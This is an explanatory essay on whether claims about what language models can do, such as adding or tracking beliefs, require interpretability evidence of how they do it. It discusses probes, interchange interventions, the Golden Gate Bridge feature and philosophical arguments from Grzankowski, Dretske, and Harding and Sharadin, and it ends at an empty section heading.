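# Whether claims about what a language model can do need evidence of how it does it

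## What a claim about a model's capacity says

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers, companies and journalists often say that the models can add, reason, understand a language or keep track of what people believe, and others deny it just as firmly. Computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about what would justify either claim. Some want evidence of what happens inside the model between question and answer, while others think good tests of the answers are enough, or at least should come first.

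Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 addition problems right, each with two numbers of up to three digits. One researcher concludes that it can add, as a teacher would of a pupil with that score. A colleague accepts the score but won't say that the model can add until someone finds out which steps it takes. It may have met many of these sums in its training text, or it may combine rough rules that happen to work for small numbers. Testing it on another thousand sums of the same sort would not settle the disagreement.

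*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of this disagreement, in which two imaginary systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION ignores air resistance and computes the distance as half of *g* (the acceleration due to gravity) times the square of the time. LOOK-UP gets 83% of a test right and EQUATION gets 76%. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding and ranks EQUATION higher, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only instances of that relation.

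The two scientists agree on every fact about the systems but disagree about whether performance constitutes understanding or is a sign of it. Chen and colleagues use this difference to distinguish "ability-based" from "model-based" accounts. An ability-based account can still favour EQUATION if the test includes a time that is missing from the table. So the two researchers arguing about addition may mean different things by "add", or they may mean the same thing and disagree about whether the thousand sums were a good test of it. More testing could help only with the second disagreement.

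### From text to probabilities

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are the model's activations. Training fixes the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives.

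After its last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For "47 + 38 =", the model therefore outputs a probability for "85" and for every other token. No programmer wrote a routine for such sums, so if the model has one, training put it into the weights.

A behavioural test uses only inputs and outputs, but the outputs include the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words as well as the text it produces. Linguists use these probabilities. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes tests in which researchers give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probability of "are" with that of "is", without asking the model anything about grammar. Internal evidence comes from the activations or weights. Anyone who holds a model's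 weights can collect it, but outsiders usually cannot if the developer keeps the weights private.

### Competence and performance

Performance is how well a model's observed behaviour meets the standard of success on a test. Competence is the underlying computational ability to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Cognitive scientists took the distinction from linguistics, and they need it because people can perform well without competence or perform badly despite having it.

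*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old in a class where pupils worked at their own pace through a fixed sequence of objectives and tests. Benny was making much better than average progress, and his teacher regarded him as one of her best pupils in mathematics. In interviews, Erlwanger found that Benny had been passing the tests on fractions and decimals with rules he had made up, and that he understood little of the concepts behind them.

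Conversely, people can fail a test of something they can do. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) reports that nearly all of the 1,436 children surveyed who work in markets in Kolkata and Delhi used complex arithmetic effectively on the job. Yet the Indian science magazine Shaastra reported in *Mind the math gap* that children who are good at market sums struggle with school problems in abstract symbols. An examiner who saw only the school test results would have wrongly concluded that these children could not calculate.

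In the Indian study, Banerjee and colleagues also found that children who attended school did better on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. On a less generous reading, perhaps neither group has a general competence in arithmetic and each has a narrower one, tied to a setting. The same doubt applies to any model that succeeds in one format and fails in another. An obstacle outside the capacity may have caused the failure, or the capacity may be narrower than its name suggests.

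### Marr's levels and the levels of evidence

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of an information-processing system must answer questions at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) returns to one of Marr's examples, a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the items are rung up in. Expectations like this match the axioms of arithmetic, so the problem the register solves is addition. Its algorithm could add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as it goes, or add binary numbers, and either algorithm could run on gears or a chip.

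Many algorithms compute the same sums, so the claim "it adds", taken at the computational level, doesn't specify which algorithm the model uses. The sceptical colleague thinks the claim should rule out at least some algorithms, such as looking up answers in a table.

Researchers apply the scheme's levels to language models in different ways. Ku and colleagues put the study of artificial neurons and their connections at the implementation level, as the counterpart of neuroscience. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) puts work on the representations and algorithms inside a trained network at a separate level above implementation. This difference hardly matters for the argument about addition, provided that a researcher who has measured some activations can then say which steps produce the sum.

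The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains a scheme that sorts evidence about a system, rather than questions about it as Marr's levels do. It illustrates the scheme with a story psychologists use to test whether children can track a false belief. Maxi leaves some chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is out someone moves it to the green one.

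At the behavioural level, a researcher asks the model where Maxi will look and scores the answer. This works with any model, and the scores can in principle be compared with human scores. However, a model can also answer "blue" because the story and its solution were in its training text.

Claims at the representational level are about what the model's activations encode. Researchers usually test them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. The probe is given only the activations and a label for each example, not the story itself, and is then tested on stories left out of its training. If a probe can recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is, then the activations carry the distinction on which the test depends. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful probe may learn to solve the task by itself, and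 that a model may carry information it never uses.

The mechanistic level addresses the risk that the model never uses the information. The researcher makes an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state, and watches the output. If shifting the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoded belief probably helps to cause the answer. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. With enough interventions, researchers can sometimes isolate a circuit, the part of the network that causes the model's behaviour on a task. This kind of evidence is also needed to call an internal state a "representation" in the strict sense that philosophers prefer, which requires that the state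 carry information about something and that the model use the state because it carries that information.

A researcher who insists on knowing a model's algorithm, the middle of Marr's three levels, can still hope to learn it from behaviour, without internal evidence. Psychologists have spent decades inferring people's mental steps from reaction times and patterns of error, mostly without examining neurons, and Ku and colleagues recommend similar methods for models.

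### Where the evidence is

Van Duijn and colleagues also graded how much work exists at each level for five capacities. Their grades for language models on their own, without added tools or memory, are these:

| Capacity | Behaviour | What the activations encode | What the model causally uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Extensive | Growing | Sparse |
| World models | Growing | Growing | Growing |
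| Tracking others' beliefs | Extensive | Sparse | Sparse |
| Self-knowledge | Growing | Sparse | Sparse |
| Consciousness | Sparse | Hardly any | Sparse |

They conclude that behavioural evidence dominates everywhere, but their own grades suggest an exception for world models (a system's internal models of the surroundings it acts in or describes), where all three kinds of evidence are growing. The internal evidence for world models is strongest in narrow domains such as the board game Othello, where researchers have read the state of the board from a small model's activations and changed its moves by editing that state. For agents (models equipped with software that lets them act, observe the result and adapt), nine of the ten cells for internal evidence are empty.

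The grades measure how much research there is, not how convincing it is. The imbalance is partly practical, because interventions require access to the weights. This restricts most of this work to small models and narrow tasks, unless the developer of a large model does it in-house. The table has no row for arithmetic, although van Duijn and colleagues mention in passing a finding that models do it with many local rules.

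### Four claims in one sentence

"The model can add" can mean at least four things, and a good deal of the argument comes from sliding between them.

It can mean that the model gets these sums right. That is a statement about performance, and marking the answers settles it.

More often the speaker means that the model has a general ability, one that covers sums nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues observe that most people who cite a benchmark mean something like this, since they have little interest in its particular items. It is hard to say how far such an ability extends. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, can it predict how objects fall in general, or only how medium-sized objects fall in a vacuum? More varied tests can narrow this down, and so can examining what the system computes.

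Someone else may mean that the model adds the way people do, perhaps column by column with a carry. This is a claim about the algorithm, and equal scores give it very little support. Models need several orders of magnitude more language than children do before they begin to pass false-belief tests. Van Duijn and colleagues take this as a sign that similar scores need not reflect similar computations. They add that psychologists have not settled how people solve these tests either, so it is uncertain what a model's method should be compared with.

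Finally, a speaker may attribute a mental state to the model, such as the belief that 47 plus 38 is 85. This claims far more than that the model answers correctly. Millière and Buckner discuss one list of conditions under which a belief-like state should usually be true, be consistent with the system's other such states, take the same form across subjects and guide what the system does. Mental terms can also add unstated assumptions. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) gives the example of "deception", which can imply an intention that the evidence for the behaviour does not establish.

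The verb "reason" is especially ambiguous. On some philosophical accounts, a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion, which makes reasoning a matter of mental states. On others, a system reasons if it applies procedures that work regardless of subject matter, which makes reasoning a general ability. Two people who disagree about whether an experiment shows that a model reasons can therefore be arguing about different claims.

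In a claim about what a model can do, the subject needs as much attention as the verb. When a model passes its sums to a calculator, the two form a system that adds very reliably, but this is no evidence about what the model does alone.

### What internal evidence is supposed to do

Internal evidence is necessary for a claim if nobody is justified in making the claim without it. It is sufficient if it would settle the matter without any behavioural test. It is merely helpful if it only makes the claim more or less likely. Van Duijn and colleagues regard mechanistic evidence as the strongest kind for claims about cognition, but want researchers to combine it with other kinds. Being the strongest evidence does not make it necessary. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, suspect that even perfect access to a model's internals may be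 neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether the model has desires, but they still include tools for examining those internals in their programme.

A standard for claims that a model has a capacity also needs a counterpart for claims that it lacks one. A failed test does not show that a capacity is missing, because something else, such as an awkward answer format, may have caused the failure. Van Duijn and colleagues cite models that could not reply in the form a false-belief test required, but whose probabilities for the possible answers might still have shown the competence. If correct answers can mislead so badly that the claim "the model can add" needs evidence of how it adds, then a researcher who claims "the model cannot add" from wrong answers alone should explain why only the first claim needs such evidence. Placing the burden of proof on whoever asserts the capacity does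 not explain this, because it supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown that the model can add.

Researchers have taken three broad positions on whether claims about what a language model can do need evidence of how it does it. Grzankowski argues in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024) that how a system arrives at its answers matters to whether it is intelligent or understands, so researchers must study what it represents and which algorithms it runs. Friedman and Duede put behaviour first, provided that the tests are severe and cover many contexts, and give internal methods a supporting role. Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that successes and failures can both mislead, and that behavioural and internal evidence must each correct the other.

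## The case for requiring evidence from inside the model

In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They gave it tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, drawing on tests psychologists use to look for intelligence in people and animals. Because the model might have memorised answers to familiar questions, they also asked it to combine ideas in ways it was unlikely to have seen. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence.

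Grzankowski finds the study impressive but thinks its method could not have supported that conclusion, whatever the model scored. He argues that the tests come from research on creatures whose likeness to us is well established, and nobody has established a comparable likeness for language models. He also argues that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it arrives at its answers, which a good mimic can hide. Models have become much better since GPT-4, but higher scores don't answer his objection, because a better mimic would get them too.

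### Tests made for children and animals

In one false-belief test, a child points to the place where someone will wrongly look for the cookies, and psychologists conclude that the child has worked out what that person believes. According to Grzankowski, they don't suspect that the child is copying a gesture because they know a great deal about children besides where they point. Adults pass such tests by thinking, evolutionary biology gives good reason to expect a child's brain to work much as an adult's does, and surgery and brain imaging support this. Thinking is therefore the best explanation of the pointing.

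He treats animals the same way. When a crow bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle, researchers can vary the task to see whether the crow adapts. A complicated but mindless routine might adapt too, and researchers set that possibility aside partly because of what biologists know about the ancestry and brains of crows.

A language model that takes the test lacks this background. It shares no ancestry with the child, it runs on silicon, and it has learned from a large share of the internet, which may include the test and its answer. Grzankowski allows that a machine might be intelligent in a way quite alien to ours. But being able to give a machine a test that works for children does not show that the test can detect that kind of intelligence.

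Grzankowski also uses this point to answer the objection that we credit other people with intelligence without examining their brains, so it seems unfair to demand more of a model. He replies that when we judge other people, we rely on their behaviour and also on our knowledge that they are built as we are, and that scientists have in fact examined many human brains.

The reply needs revising, because people credited one another with thought long before anyone knew what brains do. Presumably it was enough to see that other people were creatures of their own kind. Nobody can see this of a language model, so the reply still holds, but it no longer gives internal evidence priority over other evidence. Researchers could make up for the missing background by examining activations, checking what was in the training text, or designing new tests for models. People can also make mistakes even when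 they have that background. Benny's teacher had every reason to think his mind worked like other pupils' but still misjudged what he understood, and Erlwanger found the mistake by asking Benny more questions. Grzankowski therefore needs his second step to show that researchers must look inside the model.

### Four mimics

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played superbly, but Grzankowski notes that people don't consider it intelligent. Nearly everyone accepts that a system could imitate intelligent behaviour without being intelligent. He uses four well-known cases, only one of them real, to work out what such an imitation might lack.

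Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for seven times two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators questioned him with and without a crowd, with his blinders on and off, and with questioners who did or did not know the answers. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was reading small movements that people made without noticing, so his right answers came from a cue that had nothing to do with numbers. Better-controlled behavioural tests revealed this without anyone having to examine his brain, and Grzankowski concedes that the episode is, so far, quite supportive of the Microsoft team's approach.

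Hans depended on someone nearby who knew the answer, but there is no such person in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. In Grzankowski's version, the room is a box at a carnival. A visitor pushes a written question in Chinese through a slot and gets back a sensible reply in perfect Chinese. Inside is an English speaker who knows no Chinese and composes the reply by looking up the shapes of the characters in tables and following a flowchart. The case adds the idea that a system could handle a language correctly using only the shapes of its symbols. A suspicious visitor might still discover the trick, partly because the replies would be slow.

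In 1981 Ned Block, another philosopher, described a machine without such giveaways. He imagined that there are only finitely many sensible conversations, and that a programmer stores them all so that a computer can look up what to say next. No question within the stored conversations can expose this machine, because its replies are by design as good as a person's. Nobody could build so large a table, and philosophers dispute how relevant an impossible machine is to tests of real ones. But anyone who agrees that the machine isn't intelligent has to accept that something can give intelligent answers without being intelligent.

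A 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller answers the objection that the room and the table only follow scripts, while a language model such as GPT-4 copes with requests that nobody scripted. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts it and answers both of them. The octopus learns and adapts as it goes, but it has never connected any signal with a coconut or a tree. Grzankowski's telling leaves open whether the castaways notice the change, so cleverer questions might or might not expose the octopus.

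Bender and Koller say that the octopus probably doesn't grasp that the signals have meanings. Grzankowski thinks requiring this is too demanding, since a system would already have to understand language to qualify as understanding it. In his view, the more basic problem is that what the octopus does with a signal never depends on what the signal means, and the same is true of the room and the lookup table.

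He allows that a system that predicts the next word may be more than a mimic. If brains turned out to see by minimising prediction errors, people would still see cups on tables, and predicting words might likewise be a way of understanding them. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call it the "re-description fallacy" to treat "it only predicts the next word" as settling what happens inside a model. Someone who demands internal evidence before granting that a model understands should therefore not accept a denial based on the training task either.

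### Dretske's standard for meaning

It is hard to see how meaning could affect what a machine does. The philosopher Fred Dretske described a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word that means "love". The glass would still have broken if the same sound had meant something else. Grzankowski draws on an account Dretske published in 1988 to explain how meaning could matter.

Dretske's account starts from correlation. Suppose an animal has a brain state that reliably occurs when ripe fruit hangs overhead. The state indicates fruit, as smoke indicates fire, but it does not yet represent fruit. Now suppose that the state sometimes makes the animal reach up, and that reaching up gets it fed. Over time the reward strengthens the link between the state and the reaching. The state now causes reaching because it indicates fruit, and Dretske holds that this makes it a representation of fruit.

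A thermostat meets part of this standard. When the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. Dretske calls the bending the triggering cause. Bending turns on the boiler because an engineer wired it that way, and the engineer did so because the strip's shape tracks the temperature. Dretske calls this a structuring cause, and it brings meaning into the explanation. The thermostat's meaning comes from the engineer, whereas learning made the corresponding connection in the animal.

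Grzankowski thinks a trained network could be more like the animal. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve, so no programmer decides which internal states will drive which outputs. A state could come to drive outputs because it indicates something useful, and its meaning would then belong to the system itself. He admits that both the general requirement and Dretske's version of it are controversial.

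Millière and Buckner report a further condition from the philosophical literature, which is that a state representing a feature must be able to misrepresent it, as well as carry information about it and affect behaviour. A probe tests only whether the information is there. They compare the probe to an instrument that reads the ripples after someone throws block letters into a pond. The instrument might recover the word, but nobody would say that the pond represents it.

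Dretske's "because" also concerns how a state got its role. An experiment on a finished model can establish that a state drives an answer now, but why the state got that role depends on the model's training. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give a general reason to think that many states probably have the right kind of history. A model learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction helps it to predict text, so it probably learned whatever distinctions it has because they were useful for prediction. This argument does not trace the history of any particular state.

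### Swapping an intermediate sum

Anyone with a model's weights can list every multiplication it performs, but the list explains nothing to a human reader. Researchers want a short algorithm that is true to those details. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to test whether researchers have found one, and illustrated it with a network that adds three numbers.

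Suppose a model computes a + b + c, and a researcher thinks it first stores a + b at a certain place in the network and then adds c. She gives the model 5 + 1 + 7 and records the activations at that place, which should encode 6. Then she gives it 2 + 3 + 4, to which it would normally answer 9. While the model is working on this second sum, she overwrites the activations at that place with the recorded ones. If she is right, the model will add 6 to 4 and answer 10.

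This procedure is called an interchange intervention. The prediction is a bold one, because 10 is the wrong answer to the sum in front of the model and also to the sum that supplied the activations. Other hypotheses about what the chosen place holds lead to other answers:

| What the chosen place holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 9 |
| a alone | 12 |
| b alone | 7 |
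| a + b | 10 |
| b + c | 10 |
| The complete sum | 13 |

An answer of 10 rules out most of these rivals, but not the one in which the model stores b + c. Storing a + b and storing b + c both predict 10 because the first and third numbers both fall by 3 between the sums. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* has a pair of sums that distinguishes them. After a swap from 4 + 5 + 6 into 1 + 3 + 5, a model that stores a + b should answer 14, and a model that stores b + c should answer 12.

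One swap is therefore not enough, so researchers run many. They measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. For an exact match, Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair, which for three single digits means a million pairs, and a similar test to succeed for the place that stores c. The algorithm is then a "causal abstraction" of the network, meaning that each of its steps corresponds to some part of the network and changing the step has the same effect as changing the part. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) makes this the condition for being "licensed to claim" that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network.

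*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a later and more general treatment, relates the score to ordinary testing. If both runs use the same sum, the swap changes nothing, and the score is the share of sums the model gets right. Behavioural accuracy is therefore a special case of the internal measure, but it cannot distinguish one successful algorithm from another.

The method extends to language. Millière and Buckner describe a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". When researchers replace the relevant activations with those from the same sentence about France, the model answers "Paris", although the prompt still mentions Germany. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues also compared two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every" and "no". The network built on BERT, an early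 language model, got 88% right, and the other got 46%. The results of swapping activations agreed with these scores and helped explain them, showing that the better network partly followed the logical structure of the sentences and the weaker one did not.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer language model, until it could add three numbers (a, b and c) from 1 to 10 without error. The model kept the three numbers separate up to the fourth layer and had the complete sum by the eleventh. Between those layers, the hypothesis that it stored a + b did better than the hypotheses that it stored b + c or a + c, probably because the model reads from left to right. But even a + b fitted only some of the swaps. The model seemed to hold different quantities for different inputs, and Pîslar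 and colleagues described it better by assigning different algorithms to different sums.

One hypothesis, that the model adds all three numbers in a single step, did score perfectly at every layer. It succeeded because it specifies no intermediate steps, so a high score means little unless the hypothesis could easily have failed. The model never made a mistake on its task, yet no simple account of its intermediate steps was quite true. It would be odd to deny for that reason that it could add these numbers. Anyone who wants internal evidence before saying that a model adds therefore has to specify which algorithms would count and how closely the model must follow them.

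### Deciding whether a process is good enough

Grzankowski discusses a case in which he thinks evidence from inside a model counted against it. When a sentence mentions that John and Mary have been shopping and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", both people and GPT-2 Small complete it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the circuit responsible in GPT-2 Small in 2022. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left.

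This gives the right answer without using any knowledge of what giving is. A competent speaker might reason that John is the giver and that people rarely give things to themselves. Grzankowski stresses that a model need not solve the task the way we do, but he thinks discarding repeated names is closer to mechanical pattern matching than to thought. He is more hopeful about the small Othello network, whose record of the board seems to guide its moves. If that finding holds up and the record meets Dretske's standard, he would call it a real spark of intelligence.

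His verdict on the circuit depends on which processes he counts as intelligent, and someone with a looser standard for linguistic competence could reject it. Finding the circuit is useful either way, because it helps testers choose sentences the model might get wrong. Suppose the sentence reads "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary was thirsty, so John gave a bottle of milk to". Both names now occur twice, so the rule leaves no name to output. The model may cope in some other way, but a tester who knows the rule would try this sentence early, while one who knows only the model's score might never think of it.

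### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a more graduated way to judge what researchers find. They start from a common view in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and distinguish three kinds of connection a model could make.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. The main example comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2024 identified millions of "features" in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. The researchers found features by training a second network to express the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list.

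One feature became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and even to pictures. This showed that the feature was sensitive to the bridge, but a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have responded to the same inputs. The researchers therefore checked whether it was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco sometimes activated it weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it strongly.

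Up to this point, the feature might have carried information that the model did not use, like the ripples in the pond. The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model had previously answered questions about its physical form by saying it had none, but now it said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange colour. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature to produce its output and has something that works like a concept of the bridge.

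Sensitivity, specificity and control together are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But the intervention was cruder than swapping intermediate sums, because it pushed the feature far outside its usual range and no hypothesis had specified in advance exactly what the model should answer. It shows that the feature can dominate a conversation, which is weaker than showing that the model uses the feature to answer an ordinary question about San Francisco.

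A model has *state-of-the-world understanding* when it connects concepts to reflect facts about the world. For example, it might link its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for being in San Francisco, so that activity in the first raises activity in the second. Beckmann and Queloz also include the ability to keep track of a changing situation, and use the Othello network as their example.

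*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them. A small network learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on new ones. After much more training, it developed a general procedure and got almost all the new sums right. This change was like moving from LOOK-UP's table of measurements to EQUATION's formula. Researchers confirmed the change by disabling the general procedure and the rest of the network in turn.

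Small networks with a single task make tidier examples than large models do. According to Beckmann and Queloz, large models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from verbatim memory through crude heuristics to general procedures, and many run at once. Beckmann and Queloz cite a study by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model then largely lost the ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, while its logical reasoning mostly survived.

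This mixture of mechanisms strengthens the case for looking inside the model, because a high score doesn't show which of them produced it. But it also limits what researchers can conclude from finding a sound mechanism. In some models, researchers have identified a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument. Yet the same models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweigh the circuit. The models have the capacity in one sense, but their answers don't reliably come from it. To find out how often they do, researchers have to test the models' behaviour.

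### How much Grzankowski claims

Grzankowski thinks it very plausible that cognition requires a system to handle symbols partly because of what they mean, and that studying a model's internals is the way to find out whether it does. He expects that some models will turn out to meet this requirement. He calls his conclusion modest, and he offers no necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence or cognition.

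Grzankowski's argument is about intelligence and understanding, so it applies to other claims only as far as they imply one of these. The claim that a model gets three-digit sums right does not depend on Dretske's account, but if Grzankowski is right, the claim that it understands addition does. The claim that it has a general ability to add falls somewhere in between.

He thinks the difference can matter well outside philosophy. Two models that assess mortgage applications might both reject every Hispanic American applicant, one because it responds to a financially irrelevant property that happens by chance to coincide with ethnicity, and the other because it represents the applicants' ethnicity and acts on it. Both would be unfit for use, but in Grzankowski's view only the second implements racism, and a bank could not tell which was which from a list of their decisions. The bank might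 be able to tell by testing the models on an invented applicant with the irrelevant property and a different ethnicity, but someone would first have to work out what the property was.

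## The case for relying on behavioural tests

A bank that tries out its mortgage model on invented applicants is collecting behavioural evidence, and that may be all it needs for most purposes. But people who favour behavioural tests defend claims of different strengths. The strongest is that success on good enough tests is sufficient for saying that a model has a capacity. A more cautious claim is that researchers have to study behaviour first, because until they know what a system does, they don't know what its mechanism has to explain. Someone can accept this and still want internal evidence afterwards. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that internal evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out how a model thinks. If they are right, Grzankowski's requirement fails even if behavioural tests have faults.

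### When the output settles the matter

Behavioural evidence is most clearly enough when someone can check the output completely. Suppose an AI system proves a mathematical statement that nobody had proved before, and writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Once the proof passes, the system has proved the theorem, whatever circuits it used and whether or not it understood the proof or found it as a mathematician would. Recitation and luck might explain correct answers to the three-digit sums, but they are hardly plausible here. The system can't have recited a proof that nobody had written, and a program printing random tokens would have no realistic chance of producing a valid one.

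This claim is about one achievement, though, and a single success doesn't show how often the system fails on theorems of this difficulty. With addition, any one answer is easy to check, but the interesting claim is about all the sums that nobody has tried.

### Success when the model tries

Machine-learning researchers often define a capability in terms of behaviour, so behavioural tests are enough to establish it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, and warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed item. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and is robust to small changes of wording. By this definition, a model that gets 990 of 1,000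 sums right, and does as well when they are reworded, can add numbers of that size, regardless of how it does so.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, object that reliable success can still be a coincidence. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but this is no evidence that it can add.

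Harding and Sharadin take their remedy from an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, according to which people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. On their account, a model can do X if, under some conditions (a particular prompt format, say), it reliably succeeds at X across questions when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing X. They call being directed at X "trying" for short, without attributing any will or effort to the model.

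They also offer a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. If a model is trying to add, its answer should change when the tester changes something that affects the sum, and stay the same otherwise. For 23 + 34, the tester can replace 23 with 24, or write "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to output 57 fails because it also answers 57 to 24 + 34. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but its answer will probably change when "+" becomes "plus". The tester discards the outputs that fail and counts the successes among the rest.

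One attraction of the account is that it explains how a better prompt can raise a model's score without giving it a new capacity, since the account requires only that favourable conditions exist. It also places few limits on the method used. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, and they accept that if he had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a complete table of sums can add. Grzankowski needn't disagree, since he denies only that the table is intelligent.

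However, discarding outputs can make a program appear to have an ability it lacks. Suppose a program adds correctly when no column produces a carry and prints 50 for every other sum. It prints 50 for both 27 + 38 and 28 + 38, so the evaluator concludes that it wasn't trying and discards both outputs. It scores 100% on the remaining sums, so the definition, read as a plain if-then statement, implies that it can add. The definition even implies that a program that prints 50 every time can add, because that program never tries and so never fails when it tries.

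Harding and Sharadin see part of this problem. They advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they want evaluators to decide in advance how to test whether a model is trying. A natural repair is to limit the claim to the questions on which the model tries, for example by saying that the program can add numbers when no carrying is needed.

They also admit that behaviour never fully settles which explanation of an output is best, and that evaluators know far less about models than psychologists know about people. An evaluator may therefore have to look inside the model and intervene on its representations. So even if we define a capacity entirely by reliable success, we may still need internal evidence to find out whether a particular model has it.

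### More sums than a model could store

Ned Block's lookup-table machine shows that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. This objection is much weaker for machines that someone could actually build, because the table soon becomes too large to store. There are 10^10 whole numbers of up to ten digits, counting zero, so there are 10^20 ordered pairs to add. Even at one byte per answer, the table would take up a hundred million terabytes. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, one fifty-millionth of that.

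The training text couldn't have covered all the possible ten-digit sums. If it contained ten trillion different ones, and the model memorised them all, the model would have stored the answer to only one possible sum in ten million. The chance that even one of 1,000 randomly drawn test sums was among them would be about one in 10,000. A high score on random ten-digit sums therefore rules out memorised answers.

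A perfect score on 1,000 random sums of numbers with up to ten digits does not rule out a set of heuristics that fails on some sums. A program could handle carrying correctly but lose any carry that has to pass through five or more columns in succession. This affects about one random pair in 44,000, so a test of 1,000 random sums has a 98% chance of missing the fault. More generally, a perfect score on such a test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which allows up to about 3 × 10^17 wrong answers across the 10^20 possible pairs.

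A tester who has thought about carrying will try 9,999,999,999 + 1 and find the fault immediately. This test is purely behavioural, but choosing it took an idea about how the program might work. The tester needn't look inside the program to get that idea, since anyone who has taught arithmetic could have supplied it.

### Equal scores, different methods

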